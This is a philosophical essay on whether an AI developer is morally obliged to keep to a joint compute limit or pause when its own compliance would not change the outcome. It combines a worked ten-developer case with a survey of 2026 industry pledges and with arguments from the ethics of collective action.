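# Whether an AI developer must keep to a joint compute limit or pause when its compliance would not change the outcome

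## The question and a worked case

Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs, or in hours of chip time. A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the compute a developer may use for a training run or for research on more capable models. A pause is an agreed halt to training or releasing such models, for a set time or until some condition is met. People who propose these measures usually fear that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the systems. Neither measure does much unless several companies keep to it. If one of those companies can see that the effort will succeed without its compliance, or fail even with it, is that company still morally bound to comply?

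One fairly concrete proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would have each company log every job on its chips, measure the use of different chips in a common unit, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and disclose the split for an independent auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They expect a year alone to be too short, so governments would have to use it to set up something more durable.

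*Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, ties the halt to test results instead. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, and the other developers are told of the failure and stop related work too. They all resume only after adequate precautions are in place. A company can therefore have to stop work even if none of its own models has failed an evaluation.

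A limit could also track something other than compute, though compute is the easiest to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The moral question is the same for all of these limits, since each would have several rivals stop at a common point.

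### Why developers would have to act together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), described this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would rather that both stopped. Business Standard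 reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?* that OpenAI wants common standards for a related reason, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not lose ground to faster rivals.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a lone pause would accomplish little and would mostly change which lab is in front. He recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to halt training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

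Amodei (2026) wants a slower pace but not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. If he is right about pauses, it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to join one, and there is little point in asking whether one company's compliance matters. The case that follows therefore starts from the assumption that the joint aim is worth achieving, and leaves open how much any one participant has to do for it.

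### Ten developers and a threshold of eight

Ten comparable developers agree not to train any model above a set compute level for twelve months, to give governments and safety researchers time to catch up. The agreement succeeds if at least eight of the ten comply and fails otherwise. Its threshold, the minimum number that must comply, is eight. Its slack, the number that can breach the limit without making the agreement fail, is two. Whether the choice of one developer, J, matters depends on how many of the other nine comply.

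| Others who comply (of nine) | Total if J complies | Total if J does not | Outcome | J's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 1 to 7 | 0 to 6 | Failure either way | Futile case |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | Success only if J complies | Pivotal case |
| 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 | 8 or 9 | Success either way | Surplus case |

J's compliance would not change the outcome in either the futile case or the surplus case, but the two cases are morally very different. In the surplus case the others have held back, and if J trains anyway, it benefits from the safer year their restraint produced and also gains a commercial lead. In the futile case J's restraint would make no one safer and would give an advantage to whoever broke the limit. An argument that J is wrong to train in one case may therefore not apply in the other.

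Much also depends on where the threshold lies, and the figure of eight is assumed, not estimated. Amodei has said that a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, as Diario TI reports. If he is right, the threshold is ten out of ten and the surplus case cannot arise. J is then pivotal if all nine others comply, and otherwise the effort fails whatever J does. Alternatively, each additional developer that complies may add a few weeks of delay. In that case there is no threshold, and J always makes some difference, even if it is small.

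Suppose there is also an eleventh developer, K, with about 1% of the compute of any of the ten. K may be too small to exceed a limit on the size of a single run, in which case it would comply automatically. To give K a real choice, suppose that the limit is either low enough for K to exceed or a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities work, which a company of any size can exceed. K's choice still does not affect whether eight of the ten hold. This is the negligible case. K is irrelevant because of its size, whatever the others do, whereas J could become pivotal if one of the others changed its mind.

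### What is true and what J knows

J usually has to choose before it can know how many others are complying. It sees public statements and perhaps an auditor's report or rumours about chip orders. Larsen and Dean warn that a company could obey a restriction on some of its compute and hide or misreport the rest. Suppose J believes that eight others are keeping to the limit and goes ahead with a large training run, but one of the eight is secretly training too. Only seven developers have complied, so the effort fails. J's compliance would have changed the outcome, although J had evidence that it would not.

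Philosophers disagree about whether an act's wrongness depends on the facts or on what the agent had reason to believe, and "would not change the outcome" can be read either way. J may be blameless even if its mistake wrecked the agreement, and it may deserve blame if it gambled on a surplus that turned out to exist.

J can learn partway through the year that it is in the futile case, but it can't be sure early on that it is in the surplus case. No developer can undo a run above the limit, so once J has proof that three of the other nine have trained above it, J knows that at most six of them can comply and that the effort has failed. The surplus case requires eight others to comply until the end of the year, and a developer that has complied for five months can still break the limit in the sixth. For most of the twelve months, J can therefore only predict that enough others will comply without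 it. This reasoning treats the conduct of the other nine as fixed, although J's own choice might sway some of them.

### What "bound" can mean

Suppose J trains above the level in the surplus case, and the year of delay still happens. The seriousness of a complaint against J depends on the sense in which J was bound to keep to the level.

The mildest complaint is that J had some reason to comply, such as setting a good example, and ignored it. A company can ignore reasons of that sort without doing wrong. A pro tanto obligation is stronger because it is a moral requirement, though weightier considerations can outweigh it. If J had one, it did wrong unless it had a weightier reason not to comply. Needing the run to repair a dangerous flaw in a model already in public use could be such a reason, but extra profit would hardly be enough.

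J may also have owed its compliance to particular others, most plausibly the other nine. If so, the nine have a grievance that an onlooker lacks. They could have released J from the obligation beforehand, and they can ask for an explanation or amends afterwards. If J was legally required to comply, it could also face penalties under a statute or an enforceable contract, whether or not it had a moral duty to comply.

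In practice, a commitment can be binding in one of these senses but not another. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint. Felstead argues that American antitrust law might even prohibit a formal pause, because competitors who agree to stop developing and releasing products appear to be restricting output, and courts ordinarily treat such restrictions as illegal without hearing the justification. In that case, J's promise could itself have been illegal.

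Few would deny that J has some reason to comply. The dispute is over whether J has a pro tanto obligation to comply and, if so, to whom J owes it.

### Signatories, non-signatories and legal subjects

So far J has been a signatory, but a developer might instead have declined to sign, or might fall under a law that sets the same limit for everyone. Philosophers have long studied a parallel problem, political obligation, which is the moral duty to obey the laws of one's country. *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* explains that such obligations can arise through consent, which includes contracts and less formal promises, or from benefits received under the laws. Unlike a signatory, a developer that never signed has not consented, so any duty it has must come from another source.

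One possible reason to comply appears in an example by the philosopher George Klosko, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Political Obligation*. The residents of a territory run a mutual-protection scheme, and one of them, A, finds it too burdensome and refuses to take part. The scheme arose around A, who never asked for it. Klosko still thinks it is wrong for A to free-ride on the others' sacrifices. The entry suggests that this judgment may rest on the importance of security and a natural duty to help provide it, rather than on A's benefit. The difference matters a good deal for a developer outside the agreement, because in the futile case the others' restraint has not produced the benefit for which the developer might owe them something.

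A law binds developers whether or not they agreed to it or benefit from it. Some American states already have laws on frontier AI safety, and *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) warns of models "going rogue". Felstead notes that a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, though in June 2026 he saw no sign that one was imminent. Under such a statute, J would face the old question of whether there is a moral duty to obey a good law in a case where disobedience does no damage.

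Socrates faced a version of this question when he refused to evade his sentence in Athens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he argued that he had agreed to the laws by living there so long, that he owed the laws his birth and education, and that disregarding the sentence would be free-riding on his fellow citizens. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, also combines several grounds. He holds that fairness, a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good together make a stronger case than theories that rely on a single principle. Likewise, if J signed, benefits from the others' restraint and falls under a statute, it may still be obliged to comply even if one of these grounds fails.

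### How a company can have duties

J is a company, and it is not obvious that a company can have moral duties. Some philosophers hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, while others hold that a corporation can be responsible as a group, independently of its members (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Collective Moral Responsibility*). Pettit defends the second view in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*. He argues that conversable agents, roughly those that others can address and that can commit themselves in reply, are fit to be held responsible for what they do, and that corporations are such agents. AI developers seem to fit the description, since they sign contracts and publish policies in their own name, and outsiders hold them to both even after the people who drafted the documents have left.

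Sceptics answer that a very large firm contains at best some small groups that act as agents, perhaps a board or an executive team, and that the firm as a whole is not an agent. But particular people at J authorise each large training run. If the sceptics are right, "J's duty" is shorthand for what those people must do, and most of the arguments about J apply to them. The argument from J's promise is the hardest to apply, because the executives who signed in January may be gone by September, and a sceptic then has to explain why their successors should be bound by a commitment they never made.

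### Six answers

The main answers to J's question disagree about what could bind a developer that changes nothing.

- If compliance makes no difference to the outcome, then there is no duty to comply, and J in the surplus or futile case and K in every case may do as they like.
- J seldom knows that it is not pivotal, and with enough at stake even a small chance of making the difference can bind it.
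- On the necessary-task account, some tasks morally must be done, and both the authority to direct them and the duty to obey that authority arise from the task itself.
- Under the fair-play principle, a developer that benefits from the others' restraint owes them its share of the burden, needed or not.
- Developers answer jointly for what they jointly bring about, so J cannot excuse itself by pointing to what the others did.
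- J gave its word, and a promise binds whether or not keeping it changes anything, at least until the others' breach releases J.

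## What AI developers have pledged, and on what conditions

The ten developers and their agreement are invented. Real developers had made looser pledges by early December 2026. Most of these pledges depend either on what competitors do or on the developer's own judgement that it has done enough.

### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Since September 2023, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has had a Responsible Scaling Policy that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. At first, the policy came close to an unconditional promise to stop. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

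Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with commitments that depend on competitors. In the introduction to its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a second reason for the change was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

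Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. His account implies that the company never quite promised what many readers thought it had.

An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists three situations, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps them.

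- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument about their own systems. It will then match or exceed their level of safety, and delay until it can.
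- One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI systems now do much of the research. Neither commitment to delay applies until a model meets this definition.

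The list omits the situation most relevant here, in which two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless. Anthropic would have no significant lead, and not all of its close competitors would be safe, so it has made no commitment to delay in that case. However, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the current text adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the appendix does not cover.

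Anthropic itself decides which situation it is in. Its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approve the risk reports that justify going ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must also approve the report if a major role in the decision is played by the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other developers already create. This argument is a company's version of the claim that its own restraint makes no difference. When the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

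Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. By July, Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times without changing its three commitments about competitors.

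### A pledge to slow down if the others do

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a broader statement in June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They want the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. If systems existed to verify a slowdown, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Those systems did not exist at the time, but Anthropic undertook to help build them.

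Favaro and Clark also say that a credible pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. It would also need someone to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who rules on disputes. They think verification is harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever secretly continued could take the lead.

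The blogger behind Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge "that never has to be kept", arguing that one of the rivals will always carry on. Whether he is right depends on how many rivals have to slow down, which the June statement does not specify.

In the worked case, J's obligation depends on how many other developers must comply before its pledge applies. If J pledges to comply if all nine others do, the pledge binds it only in a surplus case. When seven others comply, J could be the required eighth, but its condition has not been met, so it may train. If J instead pledges to comply if at least seven others do, it must comply whenever its compliance would decide the outcome, and also in surplus cases. The pledge leaves J free to train only when the effort would fail even if J complied.

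The difference grows if all ten developers make the same pledge. Under the stricter condition, a single defection releases the other nine, although nine would have been more than enough. If the condition is set at seven, two developers can defect and the other eight must still comply, because each of them sees seven others complying. A third defection releases everyone. The pledges therefore tolerate two defections, which is also the most the agreement can withstand. Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors uses the stricter condition, since it applies only if all close competitors are safe.

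The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, had a condition that worked in the opposite direction. OpenAI could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. The clause concerned releases, so it would not settle what OpenAI should do under a limit on training. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that both companies' frameworks had served their purpose but focused mainly on deploying finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

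### Evaluators and an accord

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier developers, commits no company to anything. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask only for the tools that a slowdown would need, not for a slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

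Anthropic went somewhat further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever other companies did. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thinks this agreement would partly require government help for legal reasons. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

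Only the second and third steps could produce a joint limit, and Amodei gave no date or figure for either. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought the easiest international agreement would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves harder still.

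Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, as ABC News also reports. He thought that labs could begin this kind of work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also said that pacing does not mean stopping. He described OpenAI's requirement for itself to write a "safety case" arguing that a large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, is safe before starting it. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's essay, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, though supporting an essay is not a pledge.

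Amodei wrote that by the end of November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi, who considers the original commitment excellent, complains that the labs have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the labs are already falling short of the one pledge that two developers clearly share.

More companies are party to the White House Accord of 29 September, which the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei reads it as encouraging the whole industry to take steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The reported terms include neither a compute limit nor a pause. Other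 developers, including all the Chinese ones, did not sign.

### A delay and a call for legislation

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had already moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale research continues during the delay, and Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision, The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. He called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according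 to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Unlike the June statement, this delay does not depend on competitors. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether it happened as Anthropic describes. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and alone decides when the work is good enough. Tech Trenches also found the delay listed as a risk to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. It takes this as some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing also means that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month before presenting it as a first step towards the legislation Amodei wanted.

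Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed internally that this is safe. Anthropic itself decides which work falls into each category, and the critic notes that Amodei does not say who, if anyone, checks that the company keeps to the wait.

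Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Gupta quotes him in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* as writing that the wait would act "as a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". He also wants authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities. These rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would probably not cover a small developer like K. The companies they did cover would have to wait whether or not they trusted their competitors, so the conditions in the voluntary pledges would no longer matter for them.

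Amodei's essay names no bill that would impose the wait. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches summarises it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model, and only if the model threatened to imminently cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a much broader power.

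Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the essay's two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can change over time, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours perplexity as the main basis for those thresholds and promises to publish its progress on the measure. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and it thinks every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

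Tech Trenches observes that the essay sets no numerical threshold or timetable and names nobody to enforce the limits. Outsiders could most easily hold OpenAI to its pledge to publish the perplexity figures. According to the essay, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, and it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. OpenAI was therefore able to pause without any assurance from its rivals. Though the pause was temporary, it is some evidence against the idea that competition always prevents a developer from stopping first.

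### Limits that others have proposed

Larsen and Dean, rather than any of the companies, proposed the most specific ceiling, a 15% cap. The company in their example would have to cut its capabilities research by more than three quarters if its total compute stayed the same. The cap would cover any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also makes models safer. Larsen and Dean admit that this is hard to define precisely, and they are not very confident in any single detail. They think companies could adopt the audited disclosures voluntarily at first, which would let competitors trust a company that claims to be slowing down but would not oblige any company to stay under the cap.

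Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, describe a much more drastic plan in Mint. They belong to a group that published a report on a "hardwired pause". States would halt production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run models already approved. They would then phase out the older chips. The professors think this is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it relies on mirrors from a single German firm. Training a model well beyond the current frontier would also be hard to conceal, since it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The professors believe such a pause could last a decade or more.

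A hardwired pause would leave J with less to decide. States would be the parties to it, and a developer without suitable chips could not break the limit. J's choice would matter mainly in the early years, while the old chips still worked. The professors accept that the plan might fail without a thorough census of those chips, and that the American and Chinese governments may lack the patience to sustain it.

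Some legislators want to go further than any of the developers. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, it would apply even to companies that had made no pledge.

### Which of these could bind a developer

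The developers' own commitments differ in what would end them and in who could notice a breach.

| Commitment | What suspends or ends it | Who checks | What kind of commitment it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments to delay highly capable models | Losing its lead, or a close competitor without strong safeguards | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Company policy that the board can amend |
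| Anthropic's June statement on slowing down | Too few others slowing verifiably | Systems that did not exist in June | An expectation |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No stated condition | The evaluators | Two separate public pledges |
| White House Accord | No reported condition | An external auditor and a board committee | A joint text without legal force |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic's own judgement | No known outside check | A decision and a trial |
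| OpenAI's November essay | No stated condition | Nobody named | A statement of intent |

Only the White House Accord is an agreement in the ordinary sense, with several companies signing one text. Its signatories could owe one another, and perhaps the public, the controls and audits it describes. Its reported terms include no compute limit, so it does not oblige them to keep to one.

Anthropic made its pledge on evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI made its own in response, so neither company made its pledge in exchange for the other's. Still, both pledges are public and specific enough for an outsider to tell if either company falls short. Anthropic's commitments to delay are also specific and are worded as obligations ("we will delay"), but they cover only situations that Anthropic itself has to recognise. The June statement and OpenAI's November essay are statements of intent,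 apart from OpenAI's promise to publish its perplexity figures.

A company can also owe commitments to a public authority. State attorneys general secured commitments from OpenAI on safety and security decisions when it restructured, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). An attorney general is better placed than a competitor to insist on compliance. But those commitments concern how OpenAI makes its own decisions and do not set a joint limit for several companies.

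A real developer in December 2026 is therefore in much the same position on compute limits and pauses as a developer that never signed the agreement in the worked case. Anthropic would be a partial exception if it were well ahead with a highly capable model, or if its competitors were safe. Any duty other developers have to limit compute or pause would have to come from something other than a promise to their competitors.

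## The view that a developer who makes no difference is not bound

Setting aside for now whether J promised anything, there is a simple argument that J may train above the limit if its restraint would achieve nothing.

1. The point of the agreement is to prevent a harm, in which AI capabilities outrun people's ability to control them.
2. J's compliance does not affect whether that harm occurs.
3. Nobody has a duty to do something costly that affects nothing of moral importance.
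4. Therefore, J has no duty to comply.

The second premise is true by definition in the surplus and futile cases, and always true of K. Most of the dispute is about the third, which needs careful wording. Budolfson, in *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, points out that a crude version would let you steal something because another thief would have taken it anyway. He therefore limits the principle to burdensome acts that no significant reason supports, whether the reason comes from people's welfare or from rights and duties that do not depend on results.

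The principle is hard to deny in this form, but it also proves less. It frees J only if J has no other reason to comply, such as a promise or a duty of fairness. Anyone who thinks J is bound must then name a reason that still holds when compliance would not change the outcome.

### What J would give up

The argument is strongest when compliance harms other people as well as J. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If J's model would bring a treatment forward by a year, J's restraint in the surplus case could lead to deaths without making anyone safer. This harm is probably smaller in the futile case, because at least three other developers are then training above the limit and their models may do much of the same good.

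J might also lose the chance to study a more capable model for dangerous behaviour. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the risks from the weak models of the time. A model above the limit might likewise reveal problems that today's models are too weak to show. But Amodei also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and J could keep studying them during the twelve months. If he is right, the limit would hinder safety research less than J might claim.

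In Budolfson's main example, an asteroid will destroy the Earth unless everyone goes to Kansas and fires a ray gun at it. He argues that you need not spend your last days travelling there if far too few people will turn up. He thinks this is true even if each shot would delay the destruction by a thousandth of a second, and even if a human mining expedition had knocked the asteroid towards the Earth.

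J is in a similar position in the futile case, but not in the surplus case. Budolfson says that someone who won't cooperate when almost everyone else is defecting merely refuses to be a sucker, whereas someone who won't cooperate when almost everyone else does is free-riding, which he thinks is often wrong. His "Non-Cooperation Principle" therefore covers only situations in which most of the others fail to cooperate. J has nine competitors, so the principle applies only if at most four of them comply. If five or six comply, the effort still fails, but the principle no longer applies.

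Even where this view applies, J may still have a duty to support collective action. Budolfson imagines a stampede in which every runner holds a button. If more than half of them press it, a device stops everyone safely, but anyone who stops running alone dies. Each runner must press the button but may keep running. He draws the same conclusion about climate change, where people must support effective policies but need not make costly cuts in their own emissions. On this reasoning, J could train above the limit only while supporting a law that would stop everyone, including J. The comparison fits the futile case better, since in the surplus case at most one of J's competitors is still training above the limit.

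### Single acts of disobedience and single car journeys

The argument has a well-known precedent in the philosophy of law. In 1973 M. B. E. Smith argued that citizens do not have even a pro tanto obligation to do something merely because the law requires it. According to *Session 8*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on his article, Smith denies that people whose obedience has benefited a citizen can insist on that citizen's obedience when it makes no difference to their interests. He also denies that a duty to support just institutions creates the obligation, because a single act of disobedience rarely threatens an institution. When illegality is the only thing wrong with an act, as when a driver runs a stop sign on an empty road, Smith thinks the wrong is minor at most.

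If a statute set the limit, J in the surplus case could claim to be that driver. However, the driver can see that the road is empty, while J can only predict that eight others will hold out until December. The lecture notes also suggest that Smith's test gives a less clear answer about tax evasion, where breaking the law seems to make the act worse. J is more like the tax evader, since it would gain a commercial lead that its competitors had given up. Smith's argument is also less useful to a signatory, because he rejects the argument from consent on the ground that most citizens never promised to obey the law, and a signatory did agree to the limit.

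Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, reached a similar conclusion about climate change. He asked whether it is wrong to take a gas-guzzling car for a Sunday drive just for fun. Lecture notes from the University of Colorado report that he feels as if it is wrong, and so looks for a principle that would explain why. One candidate is that an act is wrong if it harms others. Blog of the APA's *climate change and individual responsibility* (2016) describes a common test, under which an act causes a harm only if it is both necessary and sufficient for that harm. One person's emissions fail the test, because a future flood would happen without them and they could not produce it alone. Sinnott-Armstrong considers several other principles and finds no defensible one that obliges individuals to cut their emissions. He allows that not driving may be morally better, according to the College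 of Charleston's outline *It's Not My Fault*. Similarly, a developer that kept to a limit when its compliance made no difference might deserve praise for doing something it did not owe.

J's effect on the outcome is much less remote than a driver's, because J is one of ten developers and a driver is one of billions. K is more like the driver. Budolfson accepts much of Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion but finds it implausible that a person's emissions play no part in causing harm. He argues that the part is too small to matter. If you make snow for your children and a few flakes land on your neighbour, you may have infringed his rights, but not seriously enough to have to stop. K could perhaps make this argument about its own training, but J could not, because it has about a tenth of the ten developers' compute.

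### Bandits and beans

Jonathan Glover's essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) contains the classic challenge to dismissing small effects in this way. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later the bandits return with moral qualms. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as before, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

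Glover concludes that an imperceptible harm still counts as a fraction of the perceptible harm it helps to produce, which he calls the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, by this principle, each bandit is responsible for the loss of a whole lunch, whether he takes it from one plate or a hundred.

The principle applies only where harm is a matter of degree. Glover contrasts such harms with an election, in which a candidate whose rival has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A vote that does not change who wins contributes no fraction of a victory. The agreement among the ten developers also has a sharp threshold, so the example of the bandits does not count against J in that case.

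They do pose one if the agreement has no threshold and each developer's restraint adds some delay. Suppose that J, K and the other nine would together gain a year by complying, and that each contributes in proportion to its compute. J's share is then a little over five weeks, which is noticeable on its own, so the principle of divisibility isn't needed to count it. K's share is about nine hours. Glover would count those nine hours if they formed part of a delay long enough to matter. But he is inclined to count a tiny effect as zero if it never combines with the effects of others' acts to make a noticeable difference.

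Budolfson grants that tiny effects may count for something, but denies that they simply add up. He imagines having to choose between shortening one person's life by two months and shortening everyone's by an imperceptible amount, for the same total loss. He thinks you should obviously spread the loss. If he is right, K's nine hours give K some reason to comply but may not outweigh what it would lose by complying.

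### "If we stop, someone else will do it"

Developers often make a different argument, that a competitor would do whatever they gave up. Glover distinguishes this from the claim that one person changes nothing. On the replacement argument, J's run would matter, so J is not surplus, but another developer would carry out an equivalent run if J cancelled its own. The argument could therefore apply even in the pivotal case. Although J's compliance would meet the threshold, the two developers still training might do all the training J had given up, and the year might be no safer.

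The argument succeeds only if a competitor can soon use what J gives up. It works best if J rents its chips, because a rival could then take over the lease, hire J's idle researchers, sign up its customers and start a run of the same size in the same month. The rival must also be outside the agreement or already breaking it, since a developer that keeps to the limit cannot use extra chips to exceed it. In the surplus case, at most one of J's nine competitors meets this condition, so J is most likely to be replaced in the futile case, unless strong developers exist outside the agreement.

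A rival will often be able to replace only part of a training run that a developer cancels. Suppose J cancels a run on 100,000 chips, of which it owns 70,000 and rents 30,000. The limit allows J to use its own chips to serve customers, so a rival can take over at most the 30,000 that J rented. J also keeps most of its staff and customers, because it stays in business under the limit.

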